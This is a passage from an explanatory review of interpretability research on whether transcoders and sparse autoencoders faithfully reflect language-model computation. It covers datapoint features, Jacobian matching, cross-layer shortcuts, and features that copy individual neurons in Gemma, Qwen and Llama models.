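When the inputs were random and mostly zero, a transcoder learned almost exactly these features. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that was active on p and produced p as its output, which he calls a datapoint feature. The network treats p like any other input and handles its three nonzero numbers separately, so the extra feature describes memorisation that did not happen.

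The datapoint feature lowers the sparsity penalty each time p appears, because it replaces the three active features that the true mechanism needs on p with one. Both solutions give the right output, so the reconstruction error doesn't count against the shortcut. The three ordinary features have to stay off on p, or the output would be too large, so the transcoder's encoder vectors for them tilt slightly away from their proper directions. Olah found that how strongly datapoint features formed depended on the product of how often p was repeated and how heavily the loss penalised active features.

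The outputs on p can't reveal the problem, but small changes to p can. One possible datapoint feature computes

p × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

| First three inputs | True output | Datapoint feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

Lowering the first number should change only the first output, but with the datapoint feature, all three change. The Jacobian is a matrix showing how much each output (row) changes with each input (column). At p, the true Jacobian for these three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the datapoint feature's Jacobian is all ones.

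The Jacobian is also useful more generally because it stays the same when a network's weights change without changing what the network computes, for example if someone reorders the neurons or doubles a neuron's input weights and halves its output weights. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum of matrices, one for each active neuron, built from that neuron's input and output vectors. It therefore summarises the weights and shows which neurons work together on a given input.

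Olah therefore tried Jacobian matching, which adds the difference between the two Jacobians to the transcoder's loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices. In the example it is 6, because six entries are 1 when they should be 0. Calculating every entry for a real model would take far too much computation, but the sum can be estimated with much less by multiplying both matrices by the same random vector and comparing the results. In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the three numbers stayed slightly tilted.

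A transcoder can score perfectly on this measure at p and still have the wrong Jacobian nearby. Suppose it keeps the datapoint feature and adds a feature that computes ReLU(100x₁ − 99.99), with a decoder value of −0.01 for the second and third outputs. On p the new feature's activation is only 0.01, so it changes those outputs by 0.0001 and adds almost nothing to a penalty on total activation. But its slope is 100 × (−0.01) = −1, which cancels the two wrong entries in the first column of the Jacobian. Two more features like it would fix the other columns. The Jacobian at p would then be perfect, but the errors in the first column would return as soon as x₁ dropped below 0.9999. A penalty closer to a count of the active features discourages this solution, because it penalizes a barely active feature almost as much as a strongly active one.

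A perfect match between the Jacobians may not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, its Jacobian will contain faint traces of those other things whenever the feature is active. A transcoder that reproduced these traces would be copying side effects of superposition. This makes it hard to know how much disagreement to accept on a real model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) has since measured how well the Jacobians of several transcoders agree with the original's in that setting.

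Olah presents this as an informal note, to be read like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The example proves that a transcoder can be mechanistically unfaithful, computing the right outputs in a different way from the original model, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models. Their training text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, but language models often memorise those too, in which case a datapoint feature would be correct.

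### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

Olah's limit on how far a transcoder can diverge depends on the transcoder having to match the model's true values after every step. A cross-layer transcoder relaxes this requirement because its features can write directly to the output of an MLP many layers later without representing anything in between.

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Lange and others show what can go wrong in a network whose weights they set by hand. It takes four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first MLP checks the two pairs:

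e = ReLU(a − b − 1)  f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second MLP combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and i is 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both MLPs perfectly, but under enough sparsity pressure none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features produced the outputs of both MLPs. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes and wrote the final answer directly, as in a lookup table. When the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each MLP, the second one learned to read e, f, g and h, as the real network does.

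The difference comes from the sparsity penalty. Once a first-layer feature is active, it can also write to the second MLP's output without adding to L0, whereas activating a second-layer feature would add one. Some penalties also depend on the length of the decoder vectors, but they usually use the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated. Four decoder vectors of length 1 then have a combined length of 2, so the penalty is half what it would be if each vector belonged to a separate feature.

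In this network, checking more inputs might not expose the shortcut. A lookup feature could compute ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), with similar features for the other three combinations. The sum of the four equals i for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions that never appeared in training. For example, with a = 0.8, b = −0.6, c = 0.9 and d = −0.9, the network gives e = 0.4, g = 0.8 and i = 0.2, and the lookup feature also gives 1.4 + 1.8 − 3 = 0.2. Intervening between the steps distinguishes the two circuits. Setting e to zero before the second MLP reads it reduces the real network's answer to 0, but the lookup feature still gives 0.2 because it never uses e.

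Real models offer only indirect evidence. In GPT-2 small, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of single-layer transcoders under otherwise matching conditions. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the influence on the most likely next token came from the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder, whereas with single-layer transcoders the influence built up steadily across the model.

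We would expect both patterns if cross-layer transcoders skip steps, but also if the method works as intended. A cross-layer transcoder is meant to represent a feature that persists over many layers only once, at the layer where it first appears, and this also moves activity towards the early layers. The Gemma comparison has a further weakness, because the existing transcoders it used came from two sources and may differ in other ways.

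One case study used the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". In an analysis with single-layer transcoders, the prediction came partly from features for forms of the word "sell" and partly from features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts. Steering the verb features in the negative direction made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and it had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

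The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these verb features. Its graph connected the prediction mostly to early features for individual words, which suggests that the model simply memorised the licence. The single-layer graph suggests that the model also uses its general knowledge of grammar. The steering results favour the single-layer account, because a direction for verb forms also affects the output on new text. But steering can activate a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use, so these results aren't conclusive, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer graph could be correct.

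They suggest penalizing each of a feature's decoder vectors separately, or letting features write only to the next few layers. Neither is a proven solution. Someone who tried the separate penalty on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were distributed across the layers.

Readers disagreed about whether these results matter. One asked why it should matter if the transcoder solves the Boolean task in a single layer, since one layer is enough. The researchers replied that the transcoder is meant to show how the original network solved the task, and that network used two steps. Another reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on unusual inputs. The researchers thought this too narrow, because two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers.

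How much this matters depends on what the circuit is for. A lookup table may be good enough for predicting the network's answers, but it can't show whether a model works through the intermediate steps of a maths problem or recalls the answer, because it can make multi-step reasoning look like recall. It also gives wrong predictions about interventions. The cross-layer circuit implies that removing e makes no difference to the answer, but in the real network removing e can turn a yes into a no.

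## Do learned features match the model's own weights?

Researchers don't know the true features of a real language model, but they can inspect its weights. If a feature is a unit of the model's computation, the weights should show which part of the model writes it and which parts read it. Researchers can check this without running the model on any text, by comparing the feature's encoder and decoder vectors with the vectors the model uses to read and write at the same place.

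These comparisons show that many SAE features align with something that later parts of the model read. The transcoder features that best match the weights are mostly near copies of single neurons, so it is less clear what the other transcoder features describe.

### What reads an SAE feature

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares residual-stream SAE features with four sets of weights in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the sets belong to the next layer's attention heads. A head gives each token a query and a key, and a token attends most to tokens whose keys have a large dot product with its query.

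| Feature's vector | Weights it is compared with | What a strong match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Starting vector of each token | The token tends to activate the feature |
| Decoder | Vector that gives each token its logit | The feature raises the token's logit |
| Decoder | Query weights in the next layer | The feature changes what its token attends to |
| Decoder | Key weights in the next layer | The feature changes how much later tokens attend to its token |

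In the two token comparisons, a feature counts as semantic if its ten best-matching tokens are similar in both spelling and meaning and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, 24.0% of decoder vectors in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B were semantic.

These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each of the three cutoffs at the median of one layer, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. Moving the cutoffs to the 25th percentile raises Gemma-2-9B's share to 50.5%, and moving them to the 75th lowers it to 10.0%. The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama, early features match input tokens and late features match output tokens, and over half of the last layer's features pass. Gemma-2 uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, and its semantic features are most common at both ends of the model.

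Liu and Deng then tested the predictions about output tokens. They removed a semantic feature on the text where it was most active and measured the change in the logit of its best-matching token. As a control, they removed a non-semantic feature that was active on the same token and had a decoder vector of similar length. Across 16 layers of the two larger models, the median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and at most 0.13 for the controls.

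This comparison favours the semantic features in two ways. It uses the logit of a token they were selected to affect and the text on which they were most active, whereas the control only had to be active. A weakly active control could therefore have contributed much less, even with an equally long decoder vector. The semantic features also changed the whole output distribution far more than the controls did, which addresses the choice of token but not the difference in activation.

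For attention, Liu and Deng simulated a competition in which every feature in the dictionary could attend to every other. "Query specialists", which give more than 95% of their attention in some head to ten features, make up 39.5% of features in Gemma-2-2B, 53.8% in Gemma-2-9B and 9.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. "Key hubs", which attract a large share of attention from several features, make up between 0.9% and 6.2%. In every layer tested, removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention pattern more than removing a control did in at least 93% of pairs. Removing a key hub usually had more effect than removing a control, but it typically changed the attention from later tokens by only about 0.001.

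The simulation includes pairs of features that may never be active on the same text, so it shows what the weights allow rather than what usually happens. A feature that matches none of the four sets may still matter, since an MLP or a much later layer could read it. The interventions don't test the encoder comparison, because removing a feature removes what it writes but doesn't show what activates it. Of the four claims about causal relevance, these results mainly support the claim that later layers read the feature. They don't show that an earlier part of the model computed it as a unit.

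### Transcoder features that copy neurons

A transcoder lets us check that last claim more directly, because it imitates an MLP whose neurons have known input and output vectors. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that match individual neurons in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

These models have gated MLPs, so each neuron has two input vectors, called "gate" and "up". Let g and u be the dot products of the MLP's input with these vectors. When g is large and positive, the neuron's activation is close to g × u, which can be rewritten as

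gu = ¼ [(u + g)² − (u − g)²]

So an activation is strongly positive only when u + g is large, and strongly negative only when u − g is far from zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one with the sum of the neuron's up and gate vectors as its encoder vector and the other with their difference.

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. Such matches are very unlikely to be chance, because in Gemma 3 4B the best match between a random direction and any of an MLP's 20,480 units would typically be below 0.1. In most of the transcoders, neuron features also form a distinct cluster, so the definition doesn't depend entirely on an arbitrary cutoff.

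| Transcoder for | Share of dictionary, later half of layers | Share of active features, later half of layers | Share of active features, one layer two-thirds of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 53% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 55% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 14% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 55% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 34% | 64.9% |

The first two columns of percentages use a threshold of 0.7 and the last uses 0.6. Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but a large share of active features, because on average each is active more than ten times as often as other features. The main finding is that they account for over half of all activations in late layers. With the stricter threshold, this holds for seven of the 13 transcoders when averaged over the later half of the layers. Neuron features are less common in the early layers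 of most models; in Gemma 3 4B, for example, they make up 22% of active features in the first half of the layers.

Neuron features usually behave like their neurons too. When both vectors match well, the neuron's activation predicts almost perfectly whether the feature is active. But in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the layer's 32 most active neurons. The feature therefore seems to represent part of what the neuron does.

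SAEs trained on MLP outputs also learn features that match single neurons. In an SAE that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on the same layer, 4.4% of features had encoder and decoder vectors that both matched a single neuron's output vector, and these features made up 19.2% of activations. The SAE recovered fewer neurons than the transcoders did, even though the threshold for a match was looser, at 0.5. This fits the result from the small model with known neurons, which the transcoder recovered better than the SAE did.

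### Agreement with the MLP's Jacobian

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's to measure how much of the MLP's computation the neuron features explain, since similar weights don't show this. The transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of one matrix per active feature, so they could also add up the matrices for the neuron features and for the other features separately, and compare each total with the MLP's Jacobian.

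On Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the whole transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. Using only the neuron features gave almost exactly the same similarity, while using only the other features gave about 0.05. Five other transcoders for Gemma 3 models gave similar results in late layers, except in the last few layers.

A score of 0.05 is low, but two random matrices of this size would typically have a similarity of about 0.0004, so the other features do contain some information about the MLP's local behaviour. But they add almost nothing to what the neuron features already explain.

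A sparse transcoder can't get a perfect score, because a few dozen active features can't reproduce every component of the MLP's Jacobian. But sparsity explains only part of the shortfall. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only as many of the MLP's own neurons as the transcoder had active features, the neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder in late layers and came fairly close to the best possible score for that number of units.

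Superposition may also lower the score, since Olah expects it to blur the MLP's Jacobian. In his example of a feature spread over ten neurons, suppose the feature's own component of the Jacobian has strength 1 and the nine small components for other things have strength s. An ideal transcoder that reproduced only the large one would have a similarity of

1 / √(1 + 9s²)

With s at 0.3, this is 0.74. Lowering it to 0.3 would require s slightly above 1, which would make the "small" components larger than the main one. If the model instead spread the feature over 100 neurons, 99 small components of strength 0.32 would be enough. Blurring could therefore explain a score of 0.3, but only if features are spread much more widely than in Olah's example.

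It would not easily explain the gap between the two groups of features. If a transcoder feature correctly described something spread over many neurons, it should reproduce the large component and so match the Jacobian well, even though it matches no single neuron.

However, the Jacobian describes only the effect of small changes to the input. Removing a feature is a large change, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test most features by removing them. The low score is evidence that most non-neuron features do not compute their outputs as the MLP does, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use the directions they write to.

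Cross-layer transcoders may have a similar problem. In two of them, the features that wrote more to later layers had encoder vectors less similar to any neuron's (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). Shabalin and Piotrowski see this as preliminary evidence that the connections to later layers are unfaithful. The pattern could also appear if the connections are faithful, since a feature meant to summarise the work of several MLPs is less likely to match a single neuron in one of them.

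### Random seeds and starting points

An SAE or transcoder often learns different features when trained with a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, varying only the random starting weights within each pair. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had one with similar encoder and decoder vectors, with a similarity threshold of 0.7 for both.

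| Dictionary size | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Over 90% of neuron features recurred in the smallest and largest dictionaries. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only roughly doubled the number of recurring features, to about the number of units in the original MLP. Most of the additional features were different in each run.

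Shabalin and Piotrowski state in their abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, but the results for JumpReLU transcoders complicate that claim. A JumpReLU transcoder with about 262,000 features had 67,000 recurring features and only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features, or about four in five, were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't have an explanation for them. They could be real combinations of neurons, or regularities in the text that appear in every run. The finding that most recurring features are neuron features depends on the kind of transcoder.

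The starting weights explain some of the instability. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoder vectors of neuron features ended up almost perpendicular to their random starting directions. The other features stayed much closer to theirs, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. If many features stay near their starting directions, they will differ between runs that start from different weights. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most of the active features turned far from their starting directions, including those that matched no neuron.

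Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried starting the encoder vectors at neuron directions. In a dictionary of 256,000 features, 92% then had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, up from 11%. Training reached the same loss sooner, so the loss does little to determine how closely the features resemble neurons. The neuron features that emerge from random starting points are better evidence that neurons are the right units, because they arise during training. The 92% share is not itself evidence of this, since the researchers chose neuron directions as the starting points.

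### Neurons as an alternative to learned features

If the most faithful features are close to neurons, researchers might be able to use neurons directly. The usual objection is that a sparse set of neurons reproduces an MLP's output badly. On Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons and setting the rest to zero reconstructed the output worse than always predicting its average, and changed the model's predictions a lot.

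Shabalin and Piotrowski then passed the pruned neurons' output through a learned linear map:

ŷ = W y + b

Here y is the output of the pruned MLP, and the same W and b apply to every token. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence, although reconstruction error was still much higher. The same pattern held in several other models. Adding a skip connection and a separate correction for each neuron lowered the reconstruction error further but did not improve the predictions.

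This is possible because thousands of weakly active neurons also contribute to an MLP's output. Leaving them out causes a large squared error, but the predictions hardly change if later layers make little use of what those neurons add. It is the same problem as in the earlier example, where a dictionary could explain 99% of the variance and lose everything the model used. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

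The comparison is not quite fair to transcoders, because the linear map was trained on KL divergence as well as reconstruction error, and the public transcoders were not trained on KL divergence. SAEs improve a lot on KL divergence after a short finetune that includes it, and transcoders might too. The extra corrections are stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction, since they lowered the error without improving the predictions, even though they were trained to do both.

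Neurons can also form small circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". They ranked units by attribution, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their average values. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, and replacing only those neurons removed nearly all of it. Circuits of SAE features needed about as many units.

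Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse for two reasons. First, many used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its neurons. No nonlinearity acts on those coordinates one at a time, so there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything, and circuits made from them were about 100 times larger than circuits made from neurons. Second, earlier work mostly estimated importance by averaging gradients over several steps between two inputs. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which holds parts of the model's nonlinear operations fixed at their values for one input and then needs only one gradient calculation. They still tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

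The subject-verb agreement test used a simple task with only two possible answers, and it compared neurons with SAEs, not transcoders. But Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons for the steps of a harder task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Steering the neurons for an intermediate step, such as the state, changed the model's answer.

Neurons compare less well with transcoder features in attribution graphs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3 explained more of the influence on the output than neurons did. Neurons are also harder to interpret when they are weakly active. When a language model had to match a new text to one of two units, neurons did about as well as transcoder features if the examples came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse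 if they came from the whole range of activations.

### What neurons don't isolate

Transcoder features have a clearer advantage over neurons for specific concepts such as common word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 pairs, including "social security" and "public health", and found the transcoder feature and the neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected each pair. The text that most activated the feature contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, while the text that most activated the neuron almost never did.

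Ordinary detection scores don't show this difference. The best neurons had an average score of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a neuron can be good at telling one pair from similar phrases even if it responds more strongly to something else. The transcoder's advantage depends on how it was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder found 21.7% of the pairs, while an ordinary TopK transcoder found only 2.6%. It is also unclear whether the model treats a pair like "social security" as a unit or the transcoder learned it because the words often occur together.

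A smaller case study suggests that some non-neuron features do describe the model. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons in one MLP are active. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had two features whose strongest examples were all the word "red". One feature's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the first neuron's output vector, but 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors. In a different transcoder, the feature that matched the first neuron also responded to both "red" and "transparent", so copying a neuron can be faithful to the MLP without making it easier to understand.

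The best test by intervention comes from addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier research had traced this ability largely to 28 neurons in one MLP, which write to a small set of directions. In a transcoder for the same MLP, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features whose decoder vectors keep at least 0.4 of their length when projected onto those directions. They subtracted the features' contributions from the original MLP's output and measured how often the model still gave the right answer.

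| Contributions removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| Only the 63 features with decoder vectors close to a neuron's | 75.2% |
| Only the other 24 features | No noticeable change |

Removing all 87 features did nearly as much damage as removing the neurons, so the features together account for most of what this MLP contributes to addition. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 features that are less like neurons as artefacts of incomplete training, because removing them alone had no noticeable effect and only ten were active on the addition prompts.

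But that doesn't explain why removing the 24 features together with the other 63 lowered accuracy by a further 44.6 points. The 24 may hold a redundant copy of the same information, which matters only once the main copy is gone. Alternatively, removing the 63 may leave many answers so close to being wrong that a little more damage tips them over. In both cases, what the 24 features write affects the answer, even though they don't match individual neurons and look irrelevant when removed alone.
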